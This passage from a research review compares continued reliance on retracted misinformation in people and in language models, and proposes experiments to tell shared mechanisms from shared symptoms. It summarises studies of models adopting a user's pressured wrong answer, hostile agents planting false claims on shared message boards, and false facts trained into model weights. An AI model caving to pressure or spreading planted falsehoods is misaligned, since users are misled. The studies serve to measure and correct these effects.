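Slocum and colleagues ran the closest test in models. They used a one-line warning to explain why each false document existed, but the models still learned plausible claims.

### When journals retract papers

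Scientists can discount a retracted paper only if they know about the retraction, and many don't. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre report a randomized trial of email notifications. They divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups, and in early 2024 sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited articles in one of the groups. Over the following year, the difference between the groups in the rate of new citations was −0.007 (95 percent confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041), so the emails had no detectable effect.

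Among the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6 percent had not known about any of the retractions listed in the email they were sent. Most had therefore never received a correction before the email, which is a different failure from continued influence. The emails may have changed what these authors did without much affecting total citations, because people who got no email could still cite the articles. Someone may also cite a paper to point out that it is unreliable.

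Retractions often come too late to prevent most citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study of one research group's clinical trials, which other articles had cited more than 10,000 times. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, then declined similarly whether or not a journal had published a retraction or other notice. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, around the time of the peak.

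Conclusions drawn from retracted papers are also slow to change. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, looked at 88 reviews and clinical guidelines that had relied on 27 retracted trials. They judged that removing those trials would probably change the findings of 45 publications, 39 of them substantially. They emailed authors, and in some cases editors, about 86 of the publications. A year later, only 9 had a correction. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the share who replied from 40 to 62 percent but did not lead to more corrections. The study had no uncontacted group for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the 9 corrections would have happened anyway.

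Models have similar trouble learning about retractions. Those that Thelwall tested without web access missed most retracted papers but usually recognized a retraction when it was marked in the title. A person or model reading a labeled copy of a paper will see the label, but may not see a separate notice or email.

### When a judge tells jurors to disregard evidence

Jurors sometimes hear evidence they are not supposed to use, such as a defendant's old conviction. The judge usually tells them to disregard it. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably affected verdicts and that the instruction did not eliminate this effect.

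Telling jurors to disregard evidence can even increase its influence. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes a University of Chicago project from the 1950s in which mock jurors heard that a defendant had insurance. They awarded more money when the judge told them to disregard this than when nobody objected to it.

Excluding evidence differs from retracting it because excluded evidence may still be accurate. A juror who relies on an illegal recording breaks a rule but does not necessarily reason badly. Jurors seem to notice this difference. In an earlier experiment that Sandberg and colleagues discuss, mock jurors convicted more often after learning that a wiretap was inadmissible because it was illegal than after learning that it was unreliable.

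Sandberg and colleagues tested four additions to the judge's instruction. The defense attorney questioned why the prosecutor had mentioned the old conviction, the judge explained why old convictions are less relevant, jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, and they gave advice to future jurors. Among 624 mock jurors, the odds of a conviction were 1.47 times as high with the standard instruction as with all four additions. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction.

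This is weak evidence that the additions helped jurors disregard the old conviction. Even without them, the conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts, so there was little influence to remove. Jurors who received the additions also convicted slightly less often than those who never heard about the conviction, so the additions may just have made them more lenient.

Models that grade other models' work face a similar problem when they can see an earlier verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a low earlier score chosen at random. Seven of the eight gave lower scores on average in this condition.

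They then tested two remedies on GPT-4.1: telling it to disregard earlier scores and similar information, and having it reason step by step before judging. In one task, the models scored a summary. In the other, they judged whether 219 business messages complied with messaging rules, and the earlier verdict was always wrong.

| Task | Remedy | Earlier verdict absent | Earlier verdict present | Change |
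|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a summary | None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Score for a summary | Instruction to disregard | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Score for a summary | Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Messages sorted correctly | None | 76.3% | 68.5% | −7.8 points |
| Messages sorted correctly | Instruction to disregard | 74.4% | 74.4% | 0 |
| Messages sorted correctly | Step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% | 62.6% | −5.5 points |

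In the scoring task, the instruction raised the scores given with an earlier verdict present from 3.82 to 4.04. But it raised scores just as much when there was no earlier verdict to disregard, so the rise isn't evidence that it helped the model disregard the verdict. The instruction did stop GPT-4.1 from following the size of the earlier score, so an earlier score of 3.9 no longer led to a higher score than an earlier score of 1. The model still gave the summary a lower score whenever the extra information was there.

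In the sorting task, the instruction prevented the loss of accuracy, but the model still switched from the right answer to the earlier, wrong one in 7 of 163 cases, compared with 17 of 167 without the instruction. Each result comes from one model, and the scoring result comes from a single text, so neither supports a general rule.

Other tests on models also give mixed results. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which models checking code missed problems after receiving false assurances, and instructions did not reliably help. It also cites work in which models often ignored a wrong reference answer. *Judge AI* (2026) gave models a case based on a real war crimes prosecution and found that, unlike human judges, they were not swayed by how sympathetic the defendant was. Ignoring sympathy is easier than disregarding excluded evidence, because sympathy had no bearing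 on the legal question, while an old conviction or an illegal recording may well bear on guilt.

### Taking the claim away

If telling jurors to disregard evidence is not enough, a judge can declare a mistrial so that a new jury can hear the case without it. Courts seldom do this because it is expensive. A developer can easily do the equivalent for a model by removing the claim from the context and running the model again. This puts the model in the never-told condition, which serves only for comparison in experiments on people but can be used as a remedy here. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant information where possible, instead of telling the model to ignore it.

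Removing the claim works only if the software also finds the copies and conclusions that came from it, so provenance records matter. It is also safer to keep the correction, because if the assistant in the warehouse case has no record that the closet was empty, it may believe the next witness who reports paint there. A note saying the closet was empty would preserve the correction without repeating the false report.

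The table compares the remedies. "Indirect" means that the test on models resembles the human remedy only loosely.

| Remedy | How it should work | Effect in people | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another cause | Fills the gap in the situation model | Helps, but rarely eliminates the effect | Indirect: new values in the context work well; retraining on true facts restores answers but not always decisions |
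| Warning beforehand | Prompts people to check | Reduces the effect | Fails for plausible claims in training documents |
| Warning afterwards | Prompts people to check | Little studied for continued influence | Works for claims in the prompt; mostly fails for claims in the weights |
| Inoculation | Gives practice in resisting false claims | May eliminate the effect when the retractor is fully credible | Indirect: practice works on the trained task but transfers poorly |
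| Detailed refutation | Gives reasons to believe the correction | Works better than a plain retraction | Often works for claims in the prompt; mostly fails for plausible claims in the weights |
| Repeating the claim in the correction | Makes the conflict obvious | Helps in recent experiments | Reversed in some small models |
| Explaining how the error arose | Makes the correction more credible | No clear gain over a plain correction | Fails for plausible claims in training documents |
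| Notice of a retracted paper | Informs people who missed the retraction | Emails did not reduce citations | Notices in training data mostly fail; a label in the title usually works |
| Instruction to disregard | Asks people to set the information aside | Does not eliminate the effect and can reverse | Failed in one task and worked in another |
| Deleting the claim from the context or memory store | Removes the text itself | Machines only | Works if the software finds every copy |
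| Rebuilding conclusions from provenance records | Works them out again without the claim | Machines only | Works for some entries, but missing links leave errors |
| Editing or retraining the weights | Changes what the model learned | Machines only | Mixed: direct answers change more readily than their consequences |

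## Experiments that could tell a shared mechanism from a shared symptom

A person and an agent that both blame the paint share a symptom. If the same process causes the error in both, changes to the task should affect both in the same way. Matching results would still not prove a common cause, because a language model learns from text that people wrote and could copy the pattern of their answers without using the process that produced them. The most useful experiments are therefore those in which different causes would produce different results.

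### The nearest existing test

No published experiment seems to give language models the standard continued influence task, which describes an invented event, asks questions that call for inferences, and compares groups that were never told the false information, were told it without a correction, or were told it and then corrected. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) comes closest. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two tests, such as whether toads are frogs. In one condition, the model was given only the question. In another, a user first insisted on a particular wrong answer over several turns, with growing confidence. In others, the user then withdrew the claim or told the model to ignore it.

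The table shows the average probability that four of the models assigned to the user's wrong answer on the harder test, and how much of the user's influence disappeared when the models were told to ignore that answer.

| Model | Question only | After pressure | After "ignore that" | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 20% |
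| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 69% |

Shnaidman also counted how often each remedy returned a model to its original behavior on a test. A retraction ("I was wrong earlier") worked in 2 of 14 combinations of model and test, and deleting the conversation worked in all 14. The standard was strict, so a retraction could remove most of the effect and still fail. Neutral conversations had almost no effect, so conversation length was not the cause. Mentioning the wrong answer without arguing for it had a smaller effect than the pressure.

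Unlike in the warehouse task, the user in this experiment argued repeatedly, often against the model's existing knowledge, and the final question was about the claim itself. The models' replies agreeing with the user also stayed in the conversation, and Shnaidman notes that the experiment cannot separate their influence from the user's.

Six experiments could help identify the causes. In the table, "not run" means there seems to be no published example. Nobody seems to have run any of the six on both people and models with the same material.

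| Experiment | On people | On language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a source's reliability before or after its claim | Run | Not run |
| Offer another cause, for central and minor claims | Run in part | Not run |
| Vary delay and the number of competing claims separately | Run in part | Run in part, but not with retracted facts |
| Withdraw a reason when the answer should stay or change | Not run | Run |
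| Remove the claim, the earlier answer, or both | Impossible to run directly | Run in part |
| Fit the multinomial model to source judgements | Run | Not run |

### Revealing the source early or late

Hey and colleagues found that a source's credibility affected people's final ratings only if they knew about it before reading what the source said. They note that earlier persuasion research found the same for ordinary messages.

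Models weigh a source's reliability when the prompt states it along with the claim. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions the models could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer from a source that had supposedly been right on a stated percentage of earlier questions. The higher the percentage, the more often the models adopted the wrong answer. The experiment did not compare early with late disclosure of the source's reliability.

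A new experiment could give people and models the same news report and describe the sources either before or after their statements. It would need three versions for models:

- a model with the whole report in its context;
- an agent that summarizes the report, loses the original, and only then reads the late descriptions;
- the same agent, with a summary that must name the source of each statement.

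The model with the whole report can connect a late description to the right statement, so it should use the description. The agent whose summary omits the sources should reproduce the human result, but this would be only a shared symptom, because the agent no longer has the information needed to make that connection.

It would be better to compare the agent whose summary names the sources with people who are reminded who said what just before the final questions. If both still ignore the late descriptions, both have probably failed to revise a conclusion they had already drawn, which would favor a shared mechanism. If both now use the descriptions, both had probably lost the link between claim and source. If only the agent uses them, the causes differ.

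Saving a summary could also stop *early* disclosure from working. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) used five wordings of a hedged remark about a person's access rights to test memory software that extracts facts from conversations. Two products rewrote all five as confident statements that the person was an administrator. Four different models used for the extraction did the same with at least four of the five. An agent that read about an unreliable blogger might likewise save only the blogger's accusation. The experimenter should therefore check whether the summary includes the source and any sign of doubt.

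Some models may also change their answers too rarely for an experiment to detect an effect of timing. When Shapira and colleagues compared suggestions from users and from trustworthy sources, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent of the suggestions from users and 98 percent of those from trustworthy sources. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 percent. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus rejected useful corrections as well as false claims.

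### Another cause, for central and minor claims

If a retraction leaves a gap in the situation model, as the model-updating account suggests, offering another cause of the event should reduce the retracted claim's influence most when that claim was central to the story.

To test this, researchers could write two versions of the warehouse story. In one, paint is the only explanation for the fumes and explosions. In the other, faulty wiring already explains the fire, and paint explains only the color of the smoke. Some readers would get a plain retraction, and others would also learn that an intruder had brought in solvent. Each version also needs a group that is never told about the paint and a group that is told but never corrected, because a central claim influences readers more before it is retracted.

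If another cause reduces reliance on the paint mainly in the central version, in both people and models, the result fits a gap in the story. Because the solvent also gives them another way to explain the fumes, the questionnaire should include questions that the solvent does not answer, such as whether the owner was careless about storage. Readers should judge the owner less harshly if they have removed the paint from their understanding of the story, but may not if they have only found a better explanation for the fumes.

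The evidence would favor different causes if people changed both kinds of answer but models changed only their answers about the fumes, or if a plain retraction worked equally well on models whether the claim was central or minor.

### Delay and competition, at constant length

The retrieval-failure account predicts more reliance on a retracted claim after a delay or when other claims compete with it. An experiment has to vary delay and competition separately, because adding competing claims can also make the text longer and the correction more distant.

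*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a control for conversation length can matter. In its 414 tasks, a user reveals the requirements over several turns. In one version, the user proposes a change and then rejects it, so the model should carry on as before. In another, the user instead asks neutral questions about the same requirement. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was 55.4 percent with neither addition, 51.0 percent with the neutral questions and 47.4 percent with the rejected proposal. The neutral questions alone lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, more than half of the 8-point drop that might otherwise be attributed to the rejected proposal.

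Accuracy also tended to fall as the researchers added more neutral questions or more rejected proposals. However, a rejected proposal never took effect, whereas people first read a retracted claim as true. A proposal also concerns what a user wants, not what happened.

A stricter experiment could use 60 short reports about a fire in every condition. Of these, 1, 4 or 16 would suggest different causes that later reports retract, and the rest would be neutral. The last retraction would come either just before the question or 20 reports earlier. People would read the same reports and answer either immediately or the next day. Distance in the text only approximates a day's wait, which has no exact equivalent for a model whose context stays the same.

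If competition causes the errors in both people and models, reliance on retracted causes should rise with the number of those causes when length and distance are held fixed. Wrong answers should also favor causes that fit the question, such as paint when it asks about fumes, and a reminder of the relevant correction should help both groups. If errors depend on the number of causes in models but only on delay in people, the mechanisms differ. People who read 16 retractions may also stop trusting all the reports, so the experimenter should ask how much they believe the neutral ones.

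### Withdrawing a reason, in people too

In the candidate-selection task, the ten models Park and colleagues tested often abandoned an answer after losing one reason for it, although they should have kept it. People could do the same task, with the scores either still visible or hidden so that they have to rely on memory.

If people often mistakenly treated the candidate who had lost priority as eliminated, as some models did, that would suggest a shared misreading of what a withdrawal means. If they instead kept the original candidate when they should have switched, their error would be closer to continued influence.

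A second version could use the warehouse story. Everyone reads that the owner was careless because the closet held paint, and later that the closet was empty. Half also read that the fire exits were blocked, so only that half should still conclude that the owner was careless.

In this kind of task, people and models could get the same score but behave very differently. The models kept the original answer 46.7 percent of the time when they should have and at most 6.9 percent of the time when they should not have, a difference of about 40 points. If people kept it 90 percent of the time when they should and 50 percent when they should not, the difference would also be 40 points. They would be about as good as the models at telling the cases apart, but biased toward keeping the original answer, whereas the models are biased toward abandoning it.

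A test of agent memory shows why researchers need both figures. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that leave a team and return after the shared plans have changed. With Qwen3.5, an agent that restarted with an empty memory rejected all the outdated information but kept none of the valid information. Yet its overall accuracy was 96.4 percent, slightly above the 94.3 percent of a system that did well on both.

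Park and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed to look at the evidence again after the withdrawal. On three of the four tests, the models said yes less often when the answer should stay the same. Asking people the same question would show whether those who make mistakes on this task also think they don't need to look again.

### Removing the claim, the answer, or both

Suppose a model reads about the paint, explains the fire, reads that the closet was empty, and explains the fire again. The influence of the paint on the second explanation could come from the original claim or from the model's own first explanation. Researchers can separate these two sources by editing the conversation before the final question.

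The invented figures below give the share of final answers that rely on paint. A model that never read about paint but did read that the closet was empty scores 0.10.

| Original claim | Model's first explanation | Result if the explanation matters most | Result if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Removed | Kept | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Kept | Replaced with "Noted." | 0.16 | 0.38 |
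| Removed | Replaced with "Noted." | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The influence remaining after the retraction is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. In the third column, removing the claim reduces this by 0.06 (20 percent), and replacing the explanation reduces it by 0.24 (80 percent). These reductions add up to the whole effect, so the influence comes mostly from the model's own words.

In the last column, each change alone removes only 0.02, but both together remove the full 0.30. An experimenter who tried only one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither text mattered much.

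Real conversations can contain this kind of duplication. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) examined agents that schedule meetings through shared message boards, where hostile agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted the claim, it gave the false answer 58 percent of the time when asked again. Removing the most influential message lowered the rate to 50 percent, and removing a selected set of messages lowered it to 2 percent. Nobody had retracted the claim, so the study shows how repetition sustains a falsehood but not how well a correction works.

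Shnaidman found a similar pattern in five combinations of model and test with large effects. Removing the user's most insistent turn lowered the average remaining influence only from 0.462 to 0.408, but removing all the turns with pressure lowered it to 0.001.

Telling a model to ignore its earlier answers is not a substitute for removing them. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), this instruction lowered a model's accuracy on 300 conversations about videos from 58.0 to 54.7 percent. Automatically dropping old messages is not enough either. Ohrimenko describes a chat where the model can read only the last few messages. Message 1 gives the user's home city and message 4 repeats it, so the city still appears in message 8, after message 1 has dropped out.

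Park and colleagues tried a less complete method, blocking the prompt's last token from attending to the evidence or to the earlier answer. On the candidate task, when the answer should not have changed, blocking the earlier answer raised accuracy by 0.9 points and blocking the evidence lowered it by 12.3. The other tests showed no consistent difference. The information could have reached the answer through other tokens, so these results do not settle where the influence came from.

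Researchers can't delete a claim from a person's memory, but they can vary whether people explain the fire before reading the retraction. In the firefighter experiments, writing an explanation seemed to make a discredited belief more persistent. A shared mechanism would become more plausible if explaining the fire also made people rely more on the retracted claim about the paint, and if replacing a model's explanation reduced its reliance on that claim more than removing the claim itself did. It would become less plausible if models were influenced mostly by the original claim and people mostly by their own explanations.

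Experiments could also measure a model's internal state. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a conversation about chakras shifted how a model internally represented facts. The shift only partly reversed after the user asked the model to review its replies and it criticized them. A corrected model may therefore still differ internally from one that never had the conversation, even if its next answer is right.

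### Estimating source memory in both

The multinomial model separates memory for a source from guessing, so it could show whether people and agents that make the same number of source errors make them for the same reason. Participants would read statements about the fire from an officer and from the warehouse owner. They would later see these mixed with new statements and label each one "officer", "owner" or "new". One language model would have the full text in its context, and an agent would have only its own notes.

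People and an agent with incomplete notes might both recognize most statements but remember few of the sources, and both might guess that a remark about stock came from the owner. To test whether the cause is the same, researchers could make the sources more alike by replacing the owner with a second officer. If people infer sources from the features of a memory, their estimated source memory should fall. An agent that reads a name in its notes should be unaffected, and an agent whose notes lack names should score poorly with either pair of sources once the estimate corrects for guessing. An agent would show evidence of a similar process only if its source memory fell in the same way as people's.

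If a model never mistakes a new statement for an old one, new statements provide no guesses to analyze, so researchers could assume that the model remembers both sources equally well. For example, if it recognizes every old statement and answers "officer" for 85 percent of the officer's statements and 25 percent of the owner's, it remembers the source with probability 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. When it does not remember the source, it guesses "officer" 0.25 / 0.40 = 62.5 percent of the time.

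### Tracing an agent's error to a stage

An agent's records can show where an error began, which would help explain any match or mismatch with people. Suppose that the assistant in the warehouse case still names paint as the cause. The records might show any of these histories:

| What the records show | Stage that failed |
|---|---|
| The agent never saved the correction | Writing |
| It corrected the note about the closet but not the one about the owner | Writing |
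| It saved the correction, but the search returned only the old note | Retrieval |
| The correction was in its context, and it still blamed the paint | Answering |

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, built a tool for this kind of diagnosis. It records each operation in a memory system, such as extracting a fact or running a search, and its inputs and outputs. The links between operations form a graph, which a language model follows forward from the relevant messages.

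The aim is to find the *earliest decisive faulty operation*, meaning the one whose inputs were all correct and whose output, if fixed, would have led to the right answer as long as all later steps worked properly. In the table's second case, this is the step that should have updated the note about the owner, although the error only became visible in the answer a week later.

The researchers hand-labeled 160 real failures from four kinds of memory system. With GPT-5.4, MemTrace identified the type of error in 54 percent and the exact faulty operation in 38 percent. A version that searched the records as text found the faulty operation in 46 percent, while the model found it in 19 percent when given all the records at once. Automatic tracing is therefore useful for finding candidates but not reliable enough to provide an experiment's main result. Using the diagnoses to revise the systems' instructions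 still raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points.

MemTrace does not rerun the agent with the faulty step corrected, and it assumes that each failure has one decisive fault. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) test agents more directly in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*. They make two copies of the same saved memory and change either the question or one stored fact, but not both. If the right note is missing from the search results or ranks below an outdated one, selection failed. If the agent retrieved the right note and still answered wrongly, the failure came after selection.

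In the warehouse case, an experimenter could put the missing correction into the agent's context and ask again. If the agent stops blaming the paint, the error came from failing to retrieve the correction. If it still blames the paint, better search alone would not have fixed the error. With people, an experimenter could do the equivalent by reminding them of the correction just before asking the question.

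### What could mislead

The warehouse story has appeared in research papers for decades, so a model may have learned both the story and the expected result. Changing the warehouse to a boathouse might not be enough to keep that learning from affecting the model's answers. Wong and colleagues wrote new scenarios for their experiment on people, and tests on models should also use new ones. *The Intervention Effect of Accuracy Prompt on Misinformation Sharing* instead used news published after the models' training data ended. Prompts about accuracy still improved GPT-4o's choices about what to share, so recalling those stories from training cannot explain the improvement.

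Many tests on models also lack a proper control group that was never given the false information. In Tian and Rizoiu's work, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points lower on a broad knowledge test than the original model, but only 0.31 points lower than a model given the same amount of training on true capitals. Comparing it with the original model alone would have made the false facts seem far more harmful than they were.

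Prompt wording and answer scoring can also create or hide an effect. Researchers should write several versions of each retraction and question before seeing any results, and report all of them. They should also score whether an answer contains the false claim separately from whether it endorses or rejects it, as Liu did. The answer "some early reports mentioned paint" differs from one that blames the paint and from one that never mentions it.

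Repeated answers from one model are not separate participants. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reran 156 psychology and management experiments on three models and treated each response like a person's. A thousand answers from one model to one story can estimate precisely how that model handles that story, but they reveal little about other stories or models. For an average over stories, the number of independent answers that the data are worth is roughly

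n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of answers, m is the number per story, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same story. With 20 stories, 50 answers to each and a correlation of 0.6, this gives 1,000 / 30.4, or about 33. Adding stories would help much more than adding answers.

Finally, a result from small models may not hold for larger ones. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the very small Llama-3.2-1B answered less accurately when told to correct false information than when given no such instruction. Chen and colleagues' results also vary greatly between models. The table shows the percentage of all 414 tasks that each of four of the models completed correctly.

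| Model | No addition | Neutral questions | Rejected proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 45.7 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 31.9 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.0 | 60.9 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 58.2 |

Rejected proposals did 7 to 15 points more harm than neutral questions in the first three models. Sonnet did slightly better with rejected proposals than with neutral questions, mainly because the questions badly disrupted its coding. Testing only the two small models would have suggested that language models in general confuse rejected proposals with real ones, while testing only Sonnet would have suggested that they do not.
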